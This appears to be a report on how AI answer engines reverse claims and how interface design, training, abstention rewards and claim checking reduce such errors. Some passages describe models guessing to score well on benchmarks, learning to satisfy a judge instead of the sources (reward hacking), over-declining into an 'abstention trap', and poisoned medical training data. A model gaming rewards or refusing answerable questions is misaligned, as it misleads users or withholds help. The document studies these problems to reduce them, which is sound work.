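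The model behind an answer engine can improve overall and still learn a particular false claim. GPT-4o was far more capable than GPT-3 but still reproduced "vegetative electron microscopy". Evidence against general model collapse is therefore of little use in predicting whether an individual error will persist.

### An illustrative model of the feedback

A short calculation illustrates how copying could multiply reversed claims on the web. Its numbers are assumptions, so the result is not a forecast.

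Let x be the share of pages on some question that give the wrong answer. A share a of new pages copies answer engines, and each answer repeats one existing page chosen at random. The engine reverses a correct claim with probability d and repeats a wrong claim unchanged. The remaining new pages are wrong at rate h. The share of new pages that are wrong is therefore:

a[x + (1 − x)d] + (1 − a)h

In the long run, new pages are wrong as often as existing ones. Setting the expression equal to x and solving gives:

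x = (ad + (1 − a)h) / (1 − a + ad)

The table uses d = 0.03 and h = 0.05.

| Share of new pages that copy engines | Long-run share of wrong pages |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 99% | 76% |

The engines in this example reverse only 3% of correct claims, while other authors are wrong 5% of the time. Copying still makes the web less accurate because each copy preserves the old errors and sometimes adds a new one. If each generation of pages replaced the previous one and 90% of new pages were copies, the share of wrong claims would rise from 5% to 7.6% after one generation and about 15% after five.

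The model's biggest omission is that engines can correct wrong claims. They may compare several pages, reject a claim that conflicts with their training data, or find a fact check. If they correct a wrong claim with probability c, the denominator becomes 1 − a(1 − c − d). With 90% copying, correcting one wrong claim in five would lower the long-run share of wrong claims from 25% to about 10%. If engines corrected more than 57% of wrong claims, copying would make the web more accurate than the other authors' pages alone.

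In the model, every page is also equally likely to supply an answer, which is unrealistic. Depending on its quality, ranking could keep wrong pages out of answers or favor them. The model holds the other authors' error rate constant, though they may read AI answers too.

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) show how much these omissions can matter. They collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions, then added AI-written pages one at a time until those made up 67% of the collection. By then, AI-written pages filled about 80% of the top ten results, but the share of correct answers stayed between 68% and 71%.

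The answers stayed about as accurate because the added pages were good. A small model wrote each one by combining some of the original pages, and 67% of the new pages were correct, compared with 52% of the originals. When Yu and colleagues instead added pages with deliberately altered facts, the result depended on the ranking method. When a language model ranked the pages, almost none of the altered ones reached the top ten. With a standard method based on matching words, they filled 14% to 24% of those places at the stages reported, and the share of correct answers fell from 68% to 66%.

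This supports including correction in the model, but it doesn't test the long-run result. Yu and colleagues made the good AI-written pages from the original web pages, never from other AI-written pages, so the experiment covers only one round of the loop.

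## Interface and product choices that limit the damage

Even a good model will sometimes reverse a claim, so an engine's designers also have to decide what readers see when it does. They can make the error easier to notice, keep the answer off the page, or correct it after a complaint.

| Choice | How it interrupts the error | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show the source passage and its heading beside the claim | Readers can compare the two without opening the page | Screen space and reading time |
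| Mark doubtful sentences | The mark points readers to a particular claim | Readers also reject correct claims |
| Use wording that conveys uncertainty | Readers rely less on a weak answer | People interpret the same wording differently |
| Put a warning above the answer | Readers may check before they act | Right and wrong answers carry the same warning |
| Show that sources disagree | One page's error no longer looks like a settled fact | A fringe view can look like half of a debate |
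| Withhold the answer | Readers never see the error | Correct answers disappear too |
| Correct the answer later | People who ask afterward get a better one | Earlier readers may never find out |

### What expert users complained about

In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues watched 21 expert users compare answer engines with Google Search. Most of the researchers worked at the software company Salesforce, and they presented the study at FAccT 2025, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In 90-minute sessions, each participant used Google and one of three answer engines (YouChat, Copilot or Perplexity) and commented aloud on the results. Participants first asked questions from their own fields, followed by slanted ones about public debates.

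The researchers grouped the complaints into 16 weaknesses, including these:

| Weakness | Participants who raised it |
|---|---|
| Citations that don't support the statement | 21 of 21 |
| Too little detail | 21 of 21 |
| Picking only the parts of a source that suit the question | 19 of 21 |
| Statements without a citation | 18 of 21 |
| Overconfident wording | 16 of 21 |
| Extra work to check the answer | 14 of 21 |

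One participant objected to comparing answers with websites: "I would have just gone to the website in the first place."

Participants also clicked fewer sources on debate questions that matched their own views, an average of 0.48 compared with 1.72 on questions that went against them. Readers may therefore miss a reversed claim that confirms what they already think, even if the correct page is one click away.

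The study ends with 16 design recommendations. Four of them bear directly on reversed claims: show details of a source when the reader points at a citation, make clear which words each citation supports, distinguish text based on sources from text based on the model's memory, and give no answer when the information is missing. These are informed suggestions, because the researchers didn't build an interface that follows them to test whether people made fewer mistakes. They defined automatic measures for nine of the 16, but for none of these four.

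### Putting the passage beside the claim

A reader who checks a claim through a link has to open the page, find the right sentence and compare it with the answer. An interface can do the first two steps by showing the passage next to the claim. If an answer recommends restarting a server while its disks are rebuilding, and the passage beside it begins "While the disks are rebuilding, never:", the reader can see the mistake at once.

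The heading is essential in that case, because without it the passage would read "restart the server" and seem to confirm the reversed answer. A useful display would also include the product version and the page's date, since either can determine whether a claim applies to the reader.

Research on sources supports this idea, though it doesn't isolate the effect of showing a heading. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people often ignored links to outside pages but engaged more with evidence they could expand inside the interface. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports some evidence that people check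 answers faster with retrieved passages than by searching the full text.

Showing the source passage only when users point at a sentence may not be enough. Copilot showed source details this way, and participants in the Salesforce study praised it, but they pointed at an average of 2.10 citations per question, about the same as with Perplexity (2.12) and YouChat (2.00). They also clicked fewer sources with Copilot (0.76) than with Perplexity (1.29) or YouChat (1.07). The preview may have given them what they needed, but with only seven people using each engine, the difference in clicks could also be due to chance.

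Showing a source passage for every sentence could double the length of an answer, which is a serious drawback on a phone. Designers could keep answers shorter by showing passages only for sentences that tell the reader what to do or answer a yes-or-no question. The passages still wouldn't help when the source page itself is wrong, because they would agree with the answer.

### Marking doubtful sentences

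An engine can color the sentences it has the least support for. Li and Aral tested this in an experiment with 4,927 people. Orange marked low certainty, meaning that a search found either no other web content or content that differed from the statement. Green marked high certainty. Some participants saw only orange marks and others saw both colors.

Highlighting lowered people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The reduction was larger with orange marks alone, and it was statistically significant for five of the nine questions. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't fully support this. Nobody saw green marks alone, so the orange marks could account for the whole reduction.

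People who saw highlighted answers also clicked less and spent less time on them, so the highlighting made them doubtful without making them check. One of the five questions was the one about inflation, which had a partly reversed answer, but people again rated the answer as a whole, so the ratings don't show whether they doubted the reversed part.

A good mark should make readers reject wrong answers and keep accepting right ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a randomized experiment with 400 people that compared three designs: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. The tasks were logic problems from a law school admission test and estimating quantities in pictures. Each design reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some versions, but the designs generally didn't help people both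 accept right answers and reject wrong ones. In some groups, people became more confident after making a poor decision. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting had the same drawback, making people reject more correct answers.

Whether that drawback matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose 1,000 technicians read in an engine's answer that their drives are hot-swappable, and the answer is wrong for 20 of them. As before, a shutdown takes one hour and repairing the damage from a wrongly removed drive takes 50. The technicians lose 1,000 hours in total whether they all trust the answer or all ignore it and shut down.

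Now suppose the engine marks 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 98 of the 980 right ones as doubtful. The 110 technicians who get marked answers shut down and lose 110 hours in total, and the eight unmarked errors lead to another 400 lost hours. The total falls to 510 hours, even though 89% of the marked answers were right. But technicians may start to ignore the marks once they notice how often they are false alarms.

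### Uncertain wording and confidence labels

An engine can warn readers about an uncertain claim by beginning the sentence with "I'm not sure, but" instead of coloring it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. The phrase made people agree with the engine less often and answer more questions correctly. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Small changes in a warning's wording may therefore affect whether readers respond to it.

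Warren and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 5,151 people, that compared plain answers with answers that had confidence labels, percentages, confident or cautious wording, or sources. The questions were about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and some of the answers were wrong. These cues had small effects on how people judged the chatbot, and the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. People were skeptical of medical answers whichever cue they saw.

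Percentages look precise, but people disagree about what they measure. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues heard several interpretations, and some people switched between them. For an answer with 20 statements, "85% confidence" could mean any of the following:

- The whole answer has a 15% chance of being wrong.
- Three of the 20 statements are wrong.
- Three of the 20 statements didn't come from the cited source.

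Only the first comes close to indicating how risky it is for a technician to pull the drive. One interviewee also assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so the label could discourage users from doing the check that would have caught a reversal.

These experiments measure cues one at a time, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that people in real conversations see them in combination. A cautious phrase may have less effect beside a row of impressive links. The paper also points out that a record of what people type next doesn't show most of their later decisions.

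Uncertain wording also can't help when the engine has no sign of an error, as when a list has lost the heading that negates it. Hedging every answer would cover that case, but readers soon couldn't use the hedges to tell which answers to doubt.

### Where the warning appears

Google has said that AI Overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information. Gregory reported in The Guardian (*Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*) that no such disclaimer appeared when users first saw medical advice. It appeared only after they clicked "Show more", below the rest of the answer and in smaller, lighter type. Google replied that, in addition to the disclaimer, Overviews often recommend medical attention in the answer itself when appropriate.

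A warning in the hidden part of an answer doesn't reach someone who reads the first few lines and acts on them. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies how people interact with AI at MIT, told Gregory that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust". Moving the warning to the top would take Google little more than a line of space.

Its effect is less certain. In the 400-person experiment, the permanent disclaimer had the same mixed results as the other two designs. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's explanation of how its AI answers work, including their advantages and disadvantages. On average, this had no effect on trust, but it increased trust among people with less education, perhaps because they also read that high-quality web results reduce errors.

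A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it can't help a reader tell a correct answer from a reversed one. A specific warning, such as "This may not apply if you have lost weight," would have alerted many pancreatic cancer patients that the advice to avoid fat might be wrong for them.

### Showing that sources disagree

When two retrieved pages conflict, an engine can pick one, blend them or show the conflict. In the Salesforce study, 19 of the 21 participants complained that answers to slanted questions gave only one side. One of them opened a cited page and found that it listed both pros and cons, but the engine had used only those that suited the question.

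Google has changed what it displays when sources disagree. In August 2022 it announced that a language model would check the large text above a featured snippet against other high-quality sources. Google said this had improved the text but gave no error rate. It also reported showing 40% fewer snippets for questions with a false premise, such as "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?"

Comparing sources should catch a reversal that appears in one snippet and conflicts with most other pages, as Google's 2021 advice on seizures did. It works badly when most pages share the error, because a correct page then looks like the mistaken one.

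Displaying the conflict avoids that problem but can create a false balance, as in the Overviews that treated the conspiracy theory about 15-minute cities as one side of a legitimate debate. But technical sources often disagree because they describe different cases. If one manual allows hot-swapping and another forbids it, a helpful display would read "version 2 allows it, version 1 does not". Of the designs in these tests, Li and Aral's orange marks come closest to such a display, but they gave no detail about the conflict and also appeared when the search had found nothing.

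### Withholding answers

An engine can also decline to answer on subjects where it often fails. After the answers about eating rocks and putting glue on pizza, Google made more than a dozen technical changes in May 2024. Besides the limits on satire, forum posts and nonsensical questions, it restricted AI Overviews for queries where they had been less helpful and refined when they appear for health queries. It also said it aimed not to show them for "hard news", where facts change quickly.

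Google published no error rates from before and after these changes. Despite the restrictions, Overviews still appeared in 2026 for about a quarter of the trending health queries that Xu and colleagues tested, and for nearly all of NPR's questions about foreign propaganda.

In January 2026 Google went further and removed the Overviews for a question about the normal range for liver blood tests and for a close variant. The Guardian had reported that an Overview on this question listed numbers without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Without those conditions, a person with liver disease could have concluded that a worrying result was normal, the reverse of the correct answer.

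The newspaper found that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test), could still produce an AI Overview. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, raised the same concern. TechCrunch tried the variants some hours later and got no Overview, but Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode. Blocking particular wordings is a weak remedy because patients can phrase the question in dozens of ways. Google wrote in its 2024 post that it doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one".

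Blocking answers on a whole subject is more reliable but removes far more correct answers. If an engine is right 98% of the time on a subject, blocking it there removes 49 correct answers for every wrong one. This can still be worthwhile if the errors are dangerous or the ordinary search results are better. In NPR's test, the ordinary search results failed less often than the AI summaries above them, so hiding the summaries would probably have helped.

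Under a more precise rule, an engine would withhold an answer whenever it found no good evidence, whatever the subject. Ten participants in the Salesforce study complained that engines answered even without such evidence. One had received an answer about a combination of three elements that no paper had yet covered.

### What publishers can block

A website's owner can stop Google from quoting a page, with three settings that Google describes for featured snippets:

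- "nosnippet" blocks all text from the page, in featured snippets and in the ordinary listing.
- "data-nosnippet" blocks only the parts of the page that the owner marks.
- "max-snippet" limits the length of the quoted text. A low limit makes a featured snippet less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Only Google's nosnippet rule is guaranteed to keep a whole page out of featured snippets, but it also has the biggest drawbacks of the options. The page's entry in the results loses its description, so searchers have less reason to click on it, and the page can no longer appear in the prominent box at the top. A hospital that used the rule to stop Google from misquoting its first-aid advice would also make patients less likely to find that advice.

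Blocking part of a page reduces its visibility less than blocking all of it, but requires care. A hospital could block its whole list of things not to do after a seizure. If it blocked only the heading "Do not", the remaining list would read as advice to do those things.

Google applies the same settings to AI Overviews and AI Mode. The separate control for AI answers that it began testing in June 2026 removes much of the drawback for the publisher. Readers may still be harmed, because an engine that can't use the hospital's page may answer from a worse one. Rewriting the advice without negations, as the hospital behind the seizure snippet did, keeps the page available to engines and makes the advice harder to reverse.

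### Correcting an answer, and the German ruling

Google can change an Overview at any time, but people who read the old version won't know unless they search again. A chatbot that stores conversations could add a correction to the original answer. The experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests this is worth doing, because learning whether an answer was right outweighed all the confidence cues they tested.

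A German case shows how slowly a correction can come even when those harmed complain. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled on two Overviews about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). When someone typed the name of the companies' online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January the Overviews for that search began with "Yes" and linked the publishers to subscription traps and other dubious practices. The Overviews had mixed in information about unrelated companies, and the main source they cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publishers.

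| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2 | The publishers' lawyers send a complaint. Google replies that it can't process complaints at that email address and points to an online form, which they then use. |
| February 10 | The search still produces a similar Overview. |
| February 24 | Google asks for more information. |
| By the hearing on April 23 | A new Overview tells readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. |

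The later Overview therefore denied the link that the first ones had asserted. Google attributed the change to an update through machine learning.

Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, and that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that the Overviews were Google's own statements, because they evaluated the results in new words, had their own structure and included claims that none of the linked pages contained. It also held that readers' ability to check a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. The court compared Overview readers to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and noted that the answer was complete in itself and included no hint that it might be unreliable.

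German law protects ordinary search engines from having to check every page they list. The court didn't extend this protection to Overviews because people can search the web without them, and Google can compare an Overview with the pages behind it without contacting those pages' authors. The court considered that Google's duty to check might begin only once someone complains, but the publishers had complained. It also refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. The changed text didn't end the case, because the algorithm could produce the old claims again and Google hadn't given a binding promise not to repeat them. Each repetition can now cost Google up to €250,000.

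The decision is an interim injunction, not a final judgment on the dispute (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported on June 12 that Google would appeal and that the ruling was not yet final. On June 1 a Berlin court had taken a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. It held that users understand these texts as summaries of other websites, not as the search company's own commercial communication (Grünecker, 2026, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*). The two courts applied different laws, so both decisions could stand, but they leave the general question open.

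If higher courts follow the Munich ruling, companies will have a strong reason to handle complaints quickly and to check disputed answers against their sources. They might also stop offering such answers. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) suggests that Google could remove Overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company doesn't have that option because answers are its whole product.

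The ruling would do less to limit reversed technical claims. The publishers could sue because the Overviews damaged their reputations, but an error about the freezing point of water would give nobody those grounds. Comparing an answer with its sources would also miss any error the sources share. The court also refused to ban one claim on the publishers' list because it was at most a conclusion readers might draw from the Overviews. An answer that recommends a weedkiller but omits the warning about new grass might be allowed on similar grounds, since it never states that the product is safe for new grass.

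## Training and checking choices that reduce reversals

The design choices in the previous section mostly take effect after a model has written an answer. Developers can also make reversals less likely by training the search system and the language model differently, or by having a second model check each claim before a reader sees it.

### Training a search system to notice "not"

Search systems often overlook negations because their training examples rarely depend on them. Developers can add examples that do, each with a question and two nearly identical passages that differ in a negation. They then train the system to score the passage that answers the question above the other, a method called contrastive training.

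Van den Elsen and colleagues trained models on NevIR's 948 training pairs. An embedding model improved from passing 11.1% of the test pairs to about 50%, and a cross-encoder improved from 34.9% to about 71%. But both got worse at ordinary search, measured on MS MARCO, a large collection of real queries with few negations. The table gives the average score across queries, where each query scores 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten.

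| Model | Version kept after training | NevIR pairs passed | Ordinary search score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | Best on NevIR | 50.1% | 0.06 |
| Embedding model | Best average on both tests | 48.9% | 0.20 |
| Cross-encoder | Best on NevIR | 71.3% | 0.16 |
| Cross-encoder | Best average on both tests | 71.6% | 0.30 |

A score of 0.06 means that at least 40% of searches had no relevant passage in the top ten, since a search scores 0.1 even when its first relevant passage is in tenth place. The retrained embedding model had stopped matching exact terms, and in one example it ranked passages about other famous people above those about the person in the query. Choosing the version with the best average reduced the damage and kept almost all of the improvement on negation.

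Petcu and colleagues saw the same decline in that embedding model, from 0.35 after one pass through the training pairs to 0.06 after twenty. Mistral-7B, a larger language model that ranks passages, reached 78% on NevIR while its ordinary search score rose from 0.53 to 0.60. Larger models may therefore be able to learn negation without getting worse at ordinary search, but they are too slow to search the whole web.

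Training a system on one kind of negation doesn't always help it with another. Van den Elsen and colleagues also tested questions that exclude something, such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" Of the four types of system they trained on NevIR, only the cross-encoder improved on these questions. Training on both kinds of negation together gave good results on both.

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had a language model write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences. They trained an embedding model to place "I will probably go to school" near "I will go to school", and "I will not go to school" far away. Its NevIR score rose from 8.1% to 40.6%. Its average over 56 general tests fell from 58.8 to 57.1, but its average on the retrieval tests among them, which matter most to an answer engine, fell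 from 43.1 to 35.8. The training also treats "probably" as a minor change, so it may not help an engine preserve a source's doubts.

*NSFL* (2026) describes a method that needs no retraining. For a negated question, it doubles a passage's score and subtracts the passage's score for the same question without the negation. Suppose the right passage scores 0.80 for the negated question and 0.81 for the plain one, while the wrong passage scores 0.82 and 0.86. The wrong passage would normally rank first, but the new scores are 0.79 for the right passage and 0.78 for the wrong one. The method raised the share of NevIR pairs passed by 19 to 25 percentage points. NevIR supplies both questions, whereas an answer engine would have to write the plain one itself.

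Recent embedding models still struggle without such help. In *Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model edited documents to support the opposite claim. One edit changed a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to say that it "often remains elevated". When the edit changed less than 2% of a document, two recent embedding models ranked the original higher 56% to 58% of the time, close to chance. A word-matching method ranked it higher 84% of the time, probably because the original shared more words with the query. But word matching doesn't generally detect negation, since simple word counts pass only 2% of NevIR pairs.

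All of this training can make a search less likely to return the page with the opposite answer, which is one cause of reversed claims. It can't restore a negative heading that is missing from a passage.

### Reading the question and the passage together

Training a system to rank two near-copies correctly can push both far down the search results, and a test that compares only the two passages won't detect this. Bian and colleagues trained a ranker only on NevIR pairs, using signals such as search scores and shared words. It preferred the right passage for 56.6% of questions, up from 52.3% for the combined search ranking they started with. But the right passage was among the top three results for only 31% of questions, down from 86%.

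Reranking, which reorders only the top search results, avoids the problem. With Qwen3-14B as the reranker, the right passage came first for 59.2% of questions, up from 33.6% before reranking. BGE, a much smaller cross-encoder, put it first for 57.0%.

Of the two rerankers, BGE corrected 788 of the original ranking's wrong preferences but introduced 310 new ones, while Qwen corrected 753 and introduced 65. Qwen was much slower, taking about 6.5 hours on one graphics card, or 8.5 seconds per question, whereas BGE scored all its passages in about six minutes. A search engine could run something like BGE on every query and use the slower model only for questions where a reversal would be dangerous.

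Reranking leaves the first search unchanged, but Bian and colleagues didn't test whether it affects ordinary searches. For inversions, reranking should help featured snippets most, since they show only one passage.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model may be unsure of the answer even after a good search. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare it to a student who should always guess on an exam, because a right answer gets one point and a wrong answer or a blank gets nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score models this way, so training models to do well on these benchmarks also trains them to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made a similar argument in Nature, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better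 than a refusal when the search finds nothing useful.

Right-or-wrong scoring rewards blind guessing most on yes-or-no questions, where every wrong answer is a reversal. A random guess at someone's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, but a random "yes" or "no" is right half the time if both are equally likely.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. The instructions give a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is:

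p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the average score only above the threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should decline. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the same guess would average 0.6.

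The threshold should depend on how much harm a mistake does. In the hard drive example, a wrong "yes" wastes 49 times as much time as a correct one saves, and a penalty of 49 points corresponds to t = 0.98. A wrong "no" wastes only an hour, so a fair score would penalize it much less.

Training a model to follow a threshold proved harder than writing the formula. In an earlier attempt, the model made errors at nearly the same rate regardless of the threshold in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a common training method. The method generates several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

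Suppose half of the answers are right and earn 1 point each. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives adjusted rewards of +1 and −1. If each wrong answer loses 9 points, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, but the adjusted rewards are still +1 and −1, so the size of the penalty has no effect. He and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation and gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds, which would otherwise have dominated the training.

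In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded a Wikipedia-searching model for declining to answer, with a larger reward for questions that an earlier version usually got wrong. The table gives rough results per 100 questions for both experiments.

| Training and setting | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, threshold of 10% | 55 | 26 | 19 |
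| He and colleagues, threshold of 90% | 41 | 10 | 49 |
| Zhang and colleagues, no reward for declining | 55 | 44 | 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues, reward adjusted to the question | 53 | 28 | 19 |

Both methods prevented about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions, but 14 right answers were lost in the first experiment and only two in the second. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that Zhang and colleagues have the better method. It does show that a model can avoid wrong answers without losing many right ones when it declines mostly the questions it would have got wrong.

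The models still fell short of their accuracy targets. With a threshold of 90%, the answers in the first experiment were right only about 81% of the time. On a checked version of SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the threshold across all the thresholds tested. He and colleagues attribute errors on such questions mainly to missing knowledge, which leaves the model with little information for deciding whether to answer.

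A poorly designed reward for declining can teach a model to decline almost every question. When Zhang and colleagues trained their search model from scratch with a fixed reward of just 0.05 for declining, it declined 99.9% of the questions. A model that is rarely right at first earns more by declining than by answering, and once it declines everything, it can't discover which questions it could answer. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap", and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of such failures as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues.

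Training can also reduce wrong answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), rewarding "I don't know" cut one model's wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, while the model declined to answer 41% of the questions. This didn't work on open-ended questions because the models rarely said "I don't know", so training had little to reinforce.

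A developer can instead train the model to state its confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that this training lowered confidence in wrong answers without making the model's reasoning less accurate. The reader still gets an answer but has to decide whether to rely on it.

Commercial systems differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three products that answer questions from a customer's documents, including one from the authors' own company, CustomGPT.ai. All three were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered. But on 18 questions that the documents couldn't answer, CustomGPT.ai's product answered anyway in 17% of trials, OpenAI's in 22% and Google's in 98%. Google's product had the highest ordinary accuracy, 96.8% compared with 94.8% for OpenAI's, but OpenAI's came first when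 4 points were deducted for each wrong answer.

Confident errors also remain common among recent models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), models from six labs rated their confidence at 80 or more out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers in one part of the test. Under a provisional rescoring that counted fewer answers as wrong, the share was about 50%.

One recent score suggests that a leading model can do much better. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's model scored 4.2% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) defines the rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right, including those where it admits that it doesn't know. It lists rates from 28% to 94% for models available in June. If the current version of the test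 uses the same definition, a model with a 4.2% rate that got 50 of 100 questions right would give about two wrong answers and decline the other 48. Which training choices produced the score can't be determined from the score alone.

Rewarding a model for declining to answer prevents a reversal only when the model has some sign that it might be wrong, and it may have none when a list is missing its heading. Short-answer tests can also give full marks to an answer that omits a condition.

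### Rewarding answers that the sources support

Developers can also reward a model for staying close to its sources. During training, the model searches and writes an answer with citations, and a second model compares the answer with the cited passages. Training then makes well-supported answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues included a reward of this kind, using the open model GPT-oss-120b to judge both the final answers and the quality of the citations. Their main comparisons vary the treatment of refusals rather than citations, so they don't show how much the citation reward helped.

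The model may learn what the judge accepts instead of what the source supports. Suppose the reward is the share of an answer's statements that the cited page supports. One answer about the lawn recommends a weedkiller in spring, warns against using it on new grass and adds an unsupported tip about rain, so it scores two-thirds of a point. Another answer gives only the recommendation and scores a full point. Training on this reward would favor the second answer, even though someone who followed it could kill a new lawn.

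Training can also magnify a judge's mistakes. A judge that approves very few reversed claims would look reliable in an audit. But if those claims share a certain phrasing, training will reward a model that happens to use it, and the phrasing will become more common. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the judge, GPT-oss-120b, also wrote the 5,000 example searches that the main model first learned from, so any blind spot could have affected both the examples and the rewards. The researchers warn that a biased judge could teach a model to reject valid minority views.

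Using several judges reduces dependence on any one of them. Do Rosario and colleagues used models from three companies to grade answers and took the majority verdict. All three models agreed on 98.9% of the answers, but they were comparing short answers with known ones, which is much easier than judging whether a passage supports a claim. A developer could also keep one judge out of training and use it only for the final test, to check whether the improvement holds.

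To reduce reversals, the reward should penalize a contradicted claim more than an unsupported one. Otherwise the model gets the same penalty for adding a harmless but unsupported tip about rain as for contradicting the source by telling someone to restart a server during a rebuild. The judge also needs the full passage and an instruction to look for missing conditions.

### Checking claims before readers see them

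An engine can also make this kind of comparison every time someone asks a question, by having a checking model compare each claim in the draft with the retrieved passages. For a passage that reads "While the disks are rebuilding, never restart the server", the results might be:

| Claim in the draft | Result |
|---|---|
| Don't restart the server during a rebuild. | Supported |
| Restart the server during a rebuild. | Contradicted |
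| A rebuild takes six hours. | Not addressed |

The engine can then correct, delete or mark any claim that a passage contradicts. How well this works depends on how many contradictions the checker catches and how many good claims it flags by mistake. Suppose sources contradict 27 of 1,000 claims, the 2.7% rate that Xu and colleagues found in AI Overviews. Suppose the checker catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

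| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted by a source | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| Not contradicted | 19 | 954 | 973 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Deleting every flagged claim would lower the share of contradicted claims from 2.7% to about 0.5%, but it would also remove 19 good claims. Although the checker wrongly flags only 2% of good claims, nearly half of its flags are false alarms because good claims are far more common than contradicted ones. If it wrongly flagged 10% of good claims, it would raise about 97 false alarms alongside the same 22 correct flags. A slower, more capable model could recheck the flagged claims before the engine deletes anything.

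The 80% and 2% are assumptions, and recent results suggest that some contradictions are hard to judge. Abrishamchian and colleagues had two language models decide whether pairs of opposite claims could both be true. The models agreed about 53% of the time, barely more than chance. When two human annotators checked whether edited documents had stopped supporting the original claim, one accepted 88% of the edits and the other 58%.

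A checker can also approve both a claim and its opposite, as Qwen3-14B often did when it graded opposed passages for Bian and colleagues. When it gave the two passages different grades, the right one got the better grade 91.9% of the time. An engine could therefore check each important claim along with its reverse. If the checker finds support for both "the drive is hot-swappable" and "the drive is not hot-swappable", its approval is not evidence for either. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, now runs a similar test of whether a model's decision holds when the question is negated.

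Checking doesn't have to delay the answer much. A typical AI Overview has about 13 claims and eight references, so checking every claim against one passage from each reference would take about 104 comparisons. BGE processed about 150 pairs of questions and passages per second on one graphics card. A checker of similar size could finish in about a second, though a small model might miss more contradictions.

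Of all these methods, checking an answer against its source targets reversals most directly, because a reversed claim contradicts the source. But it misses errors in the source page, and it can catch an error caused by a missing heading only if the checker receives more text than the writer did.

### Cleaning the training data

A model can also learn a reversed claim during training, before it retrieves anything. Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce errors from their training data. They cite, among others, Alber and colleagues, who studied the effects of deliberately planting false text in the training data of medical models. Later training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions.

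Developers can clean the data in four main ways. They can filter out bad pages, remove duplicates, record where each text came from, and give reliable sources more weight. For example, if a collection contains a manual stating that a drive is not hot-swappable, a blog post stating that it is, and eight copies of the post, removing the duplicates leaves the manual and one post.

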